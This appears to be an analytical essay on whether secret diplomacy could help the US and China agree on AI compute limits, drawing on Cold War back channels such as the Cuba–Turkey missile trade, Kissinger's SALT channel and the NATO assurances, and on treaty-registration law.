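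Opposition can be useful. In *Fighting over Peace*, Andrew Reiter (2016) found that spoiling often exposes flaws in an agreement and pushes the parties to recommit to it, which can strengthen peace in the long run. A reasonable test for telling a legitimate objection from obstruction is whether changing the terms would resolve it. Conduct also matters, because a group with a fair complaint can still lie about the agreement or cheat on it. The table applies this test to each group. The right-hand column describes what each group could do, though nobody has done these things to an AI agreement so far.

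| Group | Objection that deserves a hearing | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | The government has not shown what the limit costs or how it will detect cheating | Rejecting any deal with China, whatever its terms |
| Export-control advocates | Chips sold under the deal could help China's military | Misstating what the deal allows |
| Chip makers | They need notice of lost sales, and perhaps compensation | Selling through intermediaries to evade the limit |
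| AI companies | The ceiling is impossible to measure, or inspections would expose trade secrets | Splitting one training run among subsidiaries to stay under the ceiling |
| Open-weight developers | Small firms and defenders need models they can run themselves | Rushing out a dangerous model before the rules take effect |
| Security services | Inspectors could learn military secrets | Hiding their own side's breaches from political leaders |
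| Allies | They would have to enforce rules they had no part in writing | Withholding cooperation to win an unrelated concession |
| Third states | Limits could deny them useful technology | Offering a haven for forbidden training |

On the evidence so far, the most important sceptic is President Trump, who has rejected calls to slow frontier AI development. Secret talks can protect a leader from opponents at home, but only if that leader already wants a limit.

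### Is it right to leave people out?

Secrecy makes it hard to hold anyone to account. Fischer (2022), an editor at the Israel State Archives, writes that nobody has found a record of the secret Norwegian talks in the archives' government files, even for the period after officials joined them. Historians had to wait for one of the negotiators, Yair Hirschfeld, to hand over his own papers. If the negotiators of an AI limit left no better record, a later government might be unable to find out why they chose a particular ceiling or what they promised in exchange.

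Critics also object that the people who bear the risks have not consented to them. An agreement could set limits that are too loose and expose the public to a dangerous model, or too strict and delay a useful medicine. Either way, the consequences would fall mostly on people outside the negotiations. The choice of negotiators is also seldom neutral. Corredor and Anderson (2024) argue in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust* that the limited trust in back channels leads negotiators to rely on a narrow circle of men, which regularly excludes women and their interests from peace processes.

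A small group is also more likely to miss technical mistakes. Suppose Arden and Brell limit the computing power used in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of building a model. If they forget reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by practising tasks, developers could move much of their computing there and still comply with the letter of the agreement. An outside engineer reading a draft would probably notice the omission. The negotiators could consult a few engineers in confidence, but those engineers might share the same blind spots or have a stake in the answer.

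Defenders of secret diplomacy reply that refusing to talk also harms people. *Back Channel Negotiations* models a situation called "Dangerous Waiting", in which the threat of hostilities between two enemies lasts until they agree to de-escalate together. It concludes that back channels are, on balance, an effective way out of this situation.

Corneliu Bjola, a scholar of diplomacy, takes a more cautious position in E-International Relations' *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem*. He rejects the idea that a good enough result justifies any secrecy, because officials can rarely be sure of the result. He also rejects a blanket ban, since secret talks may be the only way for enemies to reach the point where they can talk openly. Negotiators should instead ask four questions about their own case:

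- How serious and how likely is the harm that the secret talks might prevent?
- Have they decided in advance which lines they will not cross?
- Could a public channel do the job?
- Could the way they conduct the secret talks, including their timing and choice of delegates, make matters worse?

It would currently be hard to show that US–China talks on AI need to be secret, since the acknowledged dialogue already meets behind closed doors. That might change if the dialogue collapsed, or if an AI accident threatened to turn into a military crisis and neither leader could risk being seen calling the other. Even then, Bjola's reasoning would support a short secret exchange to restart the acknowledged talks, because he thinks publicly negotiated agreements are more legitimate and more likely to be carried out.

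The test in Bjola's (2013) *The ethics of secret diplomacy* has an obvious weakness, since the officials who want secrecy also decide whether they have passed. Bjola partly anticipates this by requiring them to justify their decision with relevant principles and to reflect critically on its wider effects. He applies these standards to the secret American programme of seizing terrorism suspects and moving them between countries, but the officials who ran it presumably thought they had good reasons too. A few legislators and independent scientists, briefed in confidence during the talks, would be a better check than the negotiators' own conscience, though they might leak.

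Briefing American legislators would not address a complaint from states outside the talks. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The remark was aimed partly at American chip controls, but it would apply equally to a US–China ceiling that other countries had to accept. Pakistan has its own interests here, as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and which promises to share AI with the developing world. That self-interest does not make the complaint wrong, because these countries could suffer from an escaped American or Chinese model and could also lose access to technology under a rule meant to prevent such an escape.

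Giving every state a veto would probably make a limit impossible. But Washington and Beijing could settle the outline between themselves, then show other governments a draft early enough for them to change it, as the French changed the Geneva text in 2013. China has a particular reason to do this, because it has presented itself to developing countries as an alternative to American control of AI. A secret bargain with Washington over what those countries may build would be difficult to explain to them.

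## What did secret channels achieve in US–Soviet arms talks?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders used secrecy to make concessions, draft agreements, try out ideas and complain about cheating. Both governments have since released many of the records. Secrecy helped most when a leader had to make one simple concession that the other side could check, and it did more harm when negotiators hid technical bargaining from their own experts. It was not always necessary, since the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests came from a mainly public effort.

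### The missiles in Turkey

By 27 October 1962, Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba were almost ready, and President John F. Kennedy was under pressure to bomb or invade. On 26 October, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had implied that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the morning of the 27th, he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first condition in a formal letter. He sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately that the Jupiters would be removed too.

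Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow that night in a cable that the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, has published in translation. NATO had approved the Jupiters, and Robert Kennedy said that announcing their withdrawal now would tear the alliance apart. He asked for four or five months to arrange the withdrawal. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later recalled that nine men had agreed on the message and decided to tell nobody else. They also decided that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it.

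Khrushchev wanted the promise in writing, so on 29 October Dobrynin delivered a letter from him describing the trade. Robert Kennedy returned it the next day. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, recorded Kennedy's reason: "who knows where and when such letters can surface". Kennedy said publication could irreparably harm his political career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back before he had instructions from Moscow because he thought refusing would only weaken the promise.

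Robert Kennedy described the first meeting differently to his own government. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), he told the secretary of state that he had ruled out any deal. Somebody crossed out by hand a sentence saying that the two sides could resolve the matter in four or five months. A historian with only the American memo would have concluded that Kennedy refused the trade.

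The president did not tell Turkey, Italy, the rest of NATO or most of his own officials about the trade. The Air Force dismantled the missiles without knowing the reason, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, put a Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why. Khrushchev hid the trade from his ally Fidel Castro, who learned of it in 1963 when Khrushchev accidentally read him a document that mentioned it.

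American officials presented the withdrawal as modernisation, with Polaris missiles on submarines replacing the Jupiters. They removed the Jupiters in Italy too, so that the Turkish withdrawal would draw less attention. Turkey's generals resisted until Washington promised more military aid. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about a month later than Robert Kennedy had suggested.

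This was an easy promise to keep. The Jupiter missiles were obsolete, Kennedy already wanted them out, and the Soviet Union could check whether they were gone. Khrushchev could also have embarrassed him by revealing the trade, the kind of leverage Yarhi-Milo describes.

But the secrecy distorted what people learned from the crisis. About two weeks after it ended, Pentagon analysts who did not know about the trade concluded that Khrushchev had retreated because the United States was ready to use force, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Kennedy encouraged this view. He told former presidents Dwight Eisenhower and Harry Truman that he had not accepted the Turkish demand. He also secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for suggesting a similar trade, according to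 the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Theodore Sorensen cut the explicit references to the deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir when he edited it for publication in 1969, and he admitted this only in 1989.

The Pentagon's conclusion was incomplete, but it had some basis. Two days after the crisis, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader that he had needed to act fast because an American invasion seemed imminent. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, concluded that he had decided to withdraw before he heard about the offer on Turkey. If they are right, the concession made his retreat easier but did not cause it. Even so, officials who cited the crisis as proof that firmness works left out part of the settlement, often without knowing it.

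### Kissinger's channel in SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), a front channel with closed sessions, opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, led the American delegation. By the end of 1970 the talks had stalled. The Soviets wanted to begin by limiting only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Richard Nixon also wanted to stop the rapid growth of Soviet long-range offensive missiles.

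In January 1971 Kissinger secretly took the problem to Dobrynin. He and Nixon did not tell Smith, Secretary of State William Rogers or the secretary of defense. In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan used Nixon's secret White House recordings to trace the motives for this secrecy. Nixon and Kissinger believed that officials leaked and would settle for too little. Nixon also wanted the credit and feared that Smith and Rogers would get it. Kissinger briefed Dobrynin on what to keep from Rogers, according to documents from the National Security Archive.

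On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a breakthrough. They would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with" it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The wording left open whether the measures would cover missiles on submarines as well as those on land.

The table shows how the wording changed. Kissinger's first offer comes from the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 9 January. He described the February and March drafts to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

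| Date in 1971 | Text | What it would freeze or limit | Missiles on submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Kissinger's oral offer | New starts of land-based missiles | Left for later talks |
| 22 February | Kissinger's draft letter | Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | Not covered |
| 12 March | Soviet draft | Strategic offensive weapons, to discuss after an ABM agreement | Not specified |
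| 15 March | Kissinger's shorter draft | All strategic offensive missile launchers | Covered |
| 16 March | Joint draft | "Strategic offensive weapons" | Not specified |
| 20 May | Public announcement | "Certain measures" on offensive weapons | Not specified |

Kissinger had thought about submarines, but when Dobrynin preferred a broader phrase, Kissinger left open whether it covered them. He told Nixon that the new phrase did not change the substance, but admitted that the two sides still had to define "strategic offensive weapons".

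Kissinger told Smith about the channel over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement, and Smith objected to the text as soon as he saw it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, which is Smith's own record, says that he called the drafting imprecise and said he could take no responsibility for it. In his memoirs, Smith adds that he told Kissinger the freeze seemed to cover only land-based missiles. Kissinger told him that only a highly secretive process could have produced the result.

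Running two channels at once had already caused trouble. On a boat trip in early May, the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, spent five hours telling Smith about terms that closely matched Kissinger's secret offer. Smith, who had never heard of the offer, took them for a new Soviet proposal and told colleagues about it. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone. He said he could not tell his own government that this was not the Soviet position because "no one knows I have talked with you", according to the transcript quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything. It remains unclear whether Semenov had said too much or Moscow was using one channel to put pressure on the other. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* recounts that, on another occasion, Smith complained that he looked "like a fool with Semenov"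 because of what he had not been in a position to know.

The two governments then needed another year to turn the announcement into agreements. They disagreed about whether to negotiate the two limits together or one after the other, when the freeze would start, and whether it covered submarines. In February 1972 Dobrynin objected that a new American submarine programme seemed timed to begin just after the freeze expired, according to a later *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April and was still bargaining over submarines during Nixon's summit there in May.

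One of the last arguments concerned 60 old launchers on about 20 diesel submarines. Kissinger telephoned Smith in Helsinki for advice. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to give a categorical answer, and suggested a compromise if Nixon needed one. He then reconsidered and warned against giving the Soviets a "free ride". Kissinger retorted that these submarines had to surface to fire and carried less than 3% of the Soviet missile force. The final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44.

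Nixon and Kissinger maintained that they could not have reached the SALT agreements through the normal bureaucratic process. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger also credits the secret channel with an agreement on access to Berlin and with the Moscow summit. One clear advantage of the channel was that Kissinger spoke for the president and Dobrynin could get answers from the Soviet leadership. Smith and other critics replied that the White House could not master the technical details while also running the rest of its foreign policy. Smith also doubted there had been a breakthrough. By his account, the Soviets had wanted to link offensive and defensive limits from the start, and had only partly abandoned that position in late 1970.

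Critics also blame the secrecy for the failure to limit MIRVs, which are multiple warheads on one missile that can strike separate targets. This charge is weaker, because Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a MIRV ban before they opened the back channel on SALT. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Smith recalled that Nixon had let the delegation propose a limit in the formal talks, but with conditions that the Soviets were sure to refuse.

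The vagueness about submarines is better evidence that secrecy did harm. If Kissinger had shown the March drafts to two or three of Smith's experts, they could have pressed for a definition while the wording could still be changed. He would have risked a leak, but he could have kept the talks secret from the press while still informing the people who had to finish the agreement.

### A walk in the woods

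In November 1981 Ronald Reagan publicly offered to cancel plans to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and other missiles of similar range. This "zero option" was popular with the public, but Time judged it "simply nonnegotiable", because Moscow would have had to destroy expensive missiles while the United States gave up only missiles it had not yet deployed.

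The American negotiator, Paul Nitze, decided to look for a compromise without instructions from Washington. On 16 July 1982 he met his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, in the mountains near Geneva, in what Time describes as their last informal meeting before a two-month recess. They worked out a package during a walk:

- Each side could keep 75 launchers for intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry SS-20s with three warheads each, for a total of 225. The American launchers would carry four single-warhead cruise missiles each, for a total of 300.
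- The United States would not deploy the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that flew much faster than a cruise missile.
- The Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20 launchers in Asia at 90.
- Each side could have 150 medium-range nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe.
- British and French nuclear forces would not count.

Nitze and Kvitsinsky treated this as a joint package for both governments to consider, so that neither had formally proposed it and either could disown it. Both governments turned it down. In Washington, Pentagon officials objected that the United States would give up its fast missiles while the Soviet Union kept some of its own, and Reagan agreed with them. The private meeting let two negotiators find a possible compromise, but neither had the authority to deliver it. In Putnam's terms, their Level I deal lay outside both countries' win-sets.

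Edward Rowny, who led the parallel American talks on long-range weapons, was relieved that Nitze had not succeeded in giving up the Pershing II. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he argued that the United States would never have reached a satisfactory agreement if Nitze had. His argument gets some support from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the whole class of missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), an account from an archive of diplomats' recollections, attributes the treaty largely to NATO's unity, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and Moscow's wish to be rid of the Pershing IIs.

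But Rowny was judging with hindsight. Nobody in 1982 could have counted on Gorbachev, and the INF talks collapsed in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

Shortly before the talks collapsed, the Soviet side used another private conversation against Nitze. Kvitsinsky asked to meet him in Geneva's Botanic Garden and said that Moscow would accept cuts of 572 on each side if the United States proposed them. Nitze warned him that Washington would not present a Soviet proposal as its own. A few days later, Soviet ambassadors told five European governments that Nitze had made the offer, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. They also left out a Soviet concession on British and French forces. Informal talks let both sides deny having made an offer, but they also make it easier for one side to lie about who made it.

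### Complaints behind closed doors

The 1972 ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed suspected breaches of the SALT agreements. It met in Geneva at least twice a year. The limits were public, but neither side could publish the Commission's proceedings without the other's consent.

The State Department described the early cases in *Compliance with SALT I Agreements*, a July 1979 report that the U.S. Senate printed with a hearing of former commissioners. Four of them show what the Commission could do:

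- In 1973 American intelligence noticed new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile sites. Soviet officials explained that they were launch-control facilities. The United States gathered more evidence, accepted the explanation and closed the case in 1977.
- A Soviet air-defence radar appeared to track ballistic missiles during tests, which might have broken the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials denied a breach, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it.
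- In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. Soviet officials admitted the delay and agreed to begin no more sea trials of replacement submarines until they had caught up.
- The Soviets complained about shelters that covered American missile silos during construction work and could have hidden them from satellites. The United States reduced the size of the shelters.

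In the radar case, privacy allowed the Soviet Union to change its behaviour without admitting a violation, which a public accusation might have made harder. But the State Department had a reason to present the Commission as a success in 1979, when President Jimmy Carter was asking the Senate to approve the next agreement, SALT II.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was much harder to settle. An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defence, and this one was in the middle of Siberia. In the Commission, the American representative, General Richard Ellis, asked his counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to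 halt the work. Starodubov called the charge "groundless", as *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported. Soviet officials maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but one conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that its position and orientation contradicted the treaty.

Keeping quiet about the radar also drew criticism in Washington. Within weeks of the discovery, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) attacked the Reagan administration for failing to protest. Reagan later reported the violation to Congress and raised compliance with Gorbachev in 1985 and 1986. He wrote afterwards in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, that the Soviet Union had still not corrected its violations.

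Neither government gave the Commission much chance to resolve the dispute. *SALT Shakers*, a commentary from the time, suggested amending the treaty to allow each country one such radar in its interior, but noted that the superpowers were not seriously addressing the issue. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, Washington told its delegates to a later review of the treaty to seek the radar's dismantling but not to negotiate over the main disputes.

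Pressure outside the Commission seems to have worked better. The New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that the United States told Moscow it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets verifiably corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the breach. By then Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy in many areas, so the American threat was probably not the only reason.

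### A test ban negotiated mostly in public

Talks on banning nuclear tests dragged on from 1958 until the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, mainly because the two sides disagreed about inspections to check for underground explosions. A private conversation made the dispute worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat this would be enough. Dean denied saying so, and Kennedy replied that the American figure was eight to ten.

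On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that American, British and Soviet envoys would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left out the underground tests that had caused the deadlock.

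The envoys began work in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. Kennedy campaigned for it in public and promised the military that underground testing would continue.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had arranged the Moscow meeting in private letters with Khrushchev, and the envoys met behind closed doors. But the public knew that the talks were taking place and could read the whole treaty before the Senate voted. This combination of private talks and a public treaty was close to what Wilson's advisers had recommended in their 1918 memorandum.

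Publicity suited this agreement because many voters feared radioactive fallout, and a leader could gain support by reducing it. Khrushchev could also check that Kennedy was keeping to his announced halt, since other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance. However, the United States gave up little by halting, because it had completed a large series of tests in 1962. The treaty was also modest, since both sides kept testing underground. Nixon and Kissinger privately disparaged its strategic importance, according to Garrity and Mahan, but Nixon often spoke of how much political credit it had brought Kennedy.

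The test ban was connected to the secret bargain over Cuba. The crisis had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy had just removed the Jupiter missiles as promised. The secret bargain may have made the public test ban talks easier, though the shared fear of nuclear war could have done so on its own.

### What the cases can prove

Historians cannot use these cases to estimate how often secret talks succeed, because failed ones often leave no record. If 20 of 100 secret approaches succeeded, and historians learned about all 20 successes but only 10 of the 80 failures, they would calculate a success rate of two-thirds instead of one-fifth. Failures in public talks are harder to hide, so a comparison would make secret talks look more successful than they were.

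Historians can also give secret channels too little credit. If Sorensen and others had kept quiet and the Soviet records had stayed closed, historians might still count Cuba as a victory for public threats. The records have large gaps even for famous negotiations. Nobody has found a record of the contacts with Dobrynin on 7 and 8 January 1971 that Kissinger described to Smith, or of Kissinger's telephone call to Smith during the Moscow summit. In 2023 the American records of the talks with Turkey's generals about the Jupiters were still classified. Much of the surviving evidence comes from participants such as Kissinger and Smith, who were defending their own conduct.

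These cases are more useful for showing how particular methods succeeded or failed. For example, the dated drafts from 1971 show where the ambiguity about submarines entered the text, regardless of what Kissinger and Smith later wrote.

Any lesson for AI must also account for missiles being easier to observe than the training of a model. Smith called satellite photography a breakthrough for arms control because it removed the need for the inspections that had blocked earlier talks. He told WGBH, "I wouldn't have anything to do with an agreement that depended on trust." But satellites could not verify everything. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a January 1971 meeting records that Dobrynin asked whether the freeze would cover the quality of missiles as well as their number. Kissinger replied that it would cover only the number, because nobody could verify quality.

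Khrushchev could accept an oral promise to remove 15 missiles from Turkey because he could find out whether they had gone. But a satellite photograph of a data centre would not show a rival whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model.

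## Why do secret deals break down?

Kennedy kept his secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, but that took only six months. A limit on AI would have to last for years, which would give a secret promise more time to fail. Public agreements fail too, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy is to blame.

### What goes wrong

When a secret deal leaks, the public usually hears about it before the leaders who made it have prepared a defence. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, privately agreed to offer Italy much of Ethiopia if it ended its invasion. French newspapers printed the plan within days. The British public was outraged, Hoare resigned, and both governments dropped the plan.

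The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about the deal. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. A group of nine, the number who agreed on Kennedy's message about Turkey, would have a 19% chance of at least one leak within two years. For 50 people the chance is 70%, and for 500 a leak is practically certain.

A change of leader can also end a secret deal. The new leader may never hear of the promise, or may drop it without having to explain why to voters, and may even gain by exposing it. After the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917, they published the tsar's secret treaties with Britain and France and disowned them. Public commitments seem more likely to survive a change of leader. An article by Kurt Gaubatz, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2006), found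 that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances, even though democracies change their leaders often.

Officials who do not know about a promise can break it just by doing their jobs. Suppose Arden's president secretly promises Brell that no training run will exceed 50, and tells only two advisers. His energy ministry, which has orders to keep Arden ahead in AI, then approves power for a run of 70. Brell sees a breach, and the president cannot overrule the ministry without giving a reason.

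Secret promises are also often vague, because negotiators who don't write them down tend not to define their terms. The political scientist Charles Lipson gives an example in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). The United States and Israel had a long-standing understanding that neither would run covert operations against the other, but both expected some spying to continue. They had no agreed way to tell a serious violation from what Lipson calls "normal cheating".

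A promise that a legislature has never approved may have no force in domestic law, so courts and companies can ignore it. Legislators can also forbid the promised action without realising that they are breaking a promise.

Finally, outsiders cannot object when a state breaches a deal they don't know exists. States often keep treaties to protect their reputation with other governments or to avoid open sanctions. Deeks points out in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* that these reasons do not apply when nobody expects the treaty or the violation to come to light. The injured state can still retaliate, but it cannot ask its allies for support without revealing what it agreed to.

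### Why governments accept a weaker promise

No international court can force a powerful state to keep a treaty, so Lipson sees a treaty mainly as a way for a state to stake its reputation in public. The more formal and visible the promise, the more the state loses by breaking it. Informal agreements, which range from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, put less of a state's reputation at risk. Lipson notes that secret treaties resemble informal agreements in this respect.

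In return, informal deals give governments speed, low visibility and flexibility. The SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took seven years to negotiate, and the US Senate never approved it. An informal deal avoids that process and can spare one side a public humiliation. It is also easy to revise. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, sets its production quotas informally because the market changes so quickly.

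Informal agreements sometimes outlast formal ones. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed SALT II for years without ratifying it, although each accused the other of violations. Iraq signed a formal border agreement with Iran in 1975 that called the frontier "inviolable, permanent and final", but Saddam Hussein declared it void a few years later.

Lipson thought formal treaties suited arms control because weapons took years to build, so each side could predict what it would give up under a treaty. AI changes much faster. By his reasoning, rivals might prefer a short agreement they could revise every few months. But they would not have to hide it, since two governments can publish a non-binding statement as quickly as they can exchange secret letters.

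### Nixon's letters to Thieu

In October 1972 the United States and North Vietnam agreed on a draft peace agreement that would have left North Vietnamese troops in the South. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. Richard Nixon tried to win him over with private letters.

In *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*, Nixon (1972) gave two reasons for the heavy bombing of North Vietnam that would begin the next day, 18 December. He wanted to end the war quickly and to show how he would respond if the North broke the agreement. He was more explicit on 5 January 1973, when he promised in *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu* to "respond with full force should the settlement be violated by North Vietnam". In the same letter, he warned Thieu that Congress was turning against the war, so Thieu had some reason to doubt whether Nixon could keep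 this promise.

Later that month Nixon sent another letter. According to the Office of the Historian, the official who delivered it was also instructed to tell Thieu that Vice President Spiro Agnew would visit Saigon and that Nixon's speech would stress how fully the two governments had consulted. Nixon had also made clear that he would sign without Thieu if necessary. Thieu gave in, and the parties signed the Paris accords on 27 January.

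Congress had not seen the letters. That summer it cut off funding for American combat in Indochina from 15 August 1973, and Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, signed the measure. He resigned a year later. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, his successor, Gerald Ford, had no legal authority to bomb. Ford did not try to, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

In the last weeks of the Vietnam War, Senator Henry Jackson accused the White House of making secret promises. Time's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam* reported that Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, admitted the letters existed but insisted that Nixon had promised nothing that he and Henry Kissinger had not also said in public. By Nessen's account, Nixon had written that the United States would "react vigorously" to a wholesale violation. This was milder than "full force", but Nessen had a point. Nixon had publicly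 hinted at retaliation in early 1973, so members of Congress had at least some idea of what they were forbidding.

The United States would probably have abandoned South Vietnam even if Nixon's promise had been public. If he had asked Congress to approve it in January 1973, Congress would very likely have refused, since Democrats in both houses had just voted in party meetings to stop paying for the war. But Thieu would then have learned before he signed that he could not rely on the promise. It is also uncertain whether Nixon meant to keep it. An article on the History News Network says only that "perhaps" he and Kissinger intended to return to the war.

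### The assurances about NATO

On 9 February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker privately assured the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that NATO would move "not one inch eastward". The United States wanted Soviet consent to the reunification of Germany inside NATO. The treaty that settled Germany's status that September kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany, but it did not mention NATO membership for any other country. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and others followed. Russian leaders have accused the West of breaking a promise since the mid-1990s. NATO replied in 2014 that "no such pledge was made".

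*Deal or No Deal* (Shifrinson, 2016) describes a dispute among historians over whether the West promised not to expand NATO into Eastern Europe. Mark Kramer holds that the subject never came up in the negotiations. Mary Sarotte and others think that the two sides briefly discussed an offer that may have covered Eastern Europe, but that the West soon withdrew it and Gorbachev never obtained a promise. Shifrinson goes further, finding that American officials repeatedly gave informal assurances until the autumn of 1990 while quietly keeping the option to expand. He concludes that the later expansion broke the spirit of the talks, though it remains unclear whether Soviet leaders believed the assurances. Kramer and Shifrinson later debated the question directly in *NATO Enlargement* (2017).

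The documents have not settled whether the West promised the Soviet Union that NATO would not expand. Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, presented American, Soviet, British, French and German records and found "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security". According to History News Network's *Documents show Gorbachev was assured US wouldn't expand NATO*, these assurances continued into 1991. *“Breach of Promise” by the West*, a paper from the German government's academy for security policy (BAKS), objected that the documents were already known and that Savranskaya and Blanton had merely read them in the way they favoured. Gorbachev gave support to both sides in a 2014 interview, saying that nobody had discussed NATO expansion at the time but that it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

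Both sides can now read what Baker said, but they still disagree about whether he meant East Germany or all of Eastern Europe, and whether a remark made during bargaining counts as a promise if the final treaty leaves it out. If Gorbachev had asked for a written sentence in 1990, he would have either settled the dispute or learned that the West refused to write it.

Secrecy played only a small part in the dispute. The talks were public knowledge, and West Germany's foreign minister had proposed a similar assurance in a speech nine days before Baker's meeting. The informality of the assurances did more damage. It also mattered that the people who gave and received them soon lost power. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Baker's government left office in January 1993.

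### What the law requires

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and requires the Secretariat to publish it. The only penalty is that a party to an unregistered agreement cannot invoke it before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The agreement remains valid, as the court confirmed in 1994 in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. The penalty would matter little to the United States or China, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction and each has a veto in the Security Council.

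Governments have also found ways around registration. Megan Donaldson's *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017) traces how secret treaties persisted even in liberal democracies. Deeks draws on this history to describe how Britain and France published part of an agreement and put the rest in secret "technical" documents. Officials also left it unclear whether some texts were binding, since Article 102 does not cover non-binding promises.

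American law is stricter on this last point. Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in 1972, after discovering that presidents had made military agreements without telling it. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the act now covers many non-binding deals too. Each month the State Department must send the texts to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, and it must publish most of them, generally within about 120 days. The current law, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* (U.S. Code), counts annexes and side letters as part of the text and lets the department send classified material to Congress in a separate annex.

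A non-binding deal falls under the act if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department handed over the text. The table shows how the act would apply to a US–China deal on AI.

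| Form of the deal | Must Congress receive it? | Must the government publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and written | Yes | Yes, unless it contains classified information |
| Binding and oral | Yes, in writing | Yes, unless it contains classified information |
| Non-binding and written, with a significant effect on foreign policy | Yes | Yes, unless it contains classified information |
| Non-binding and oral | Unclear | Unclear |
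| Non-binding, made under military or intelligence authorities | No | No |

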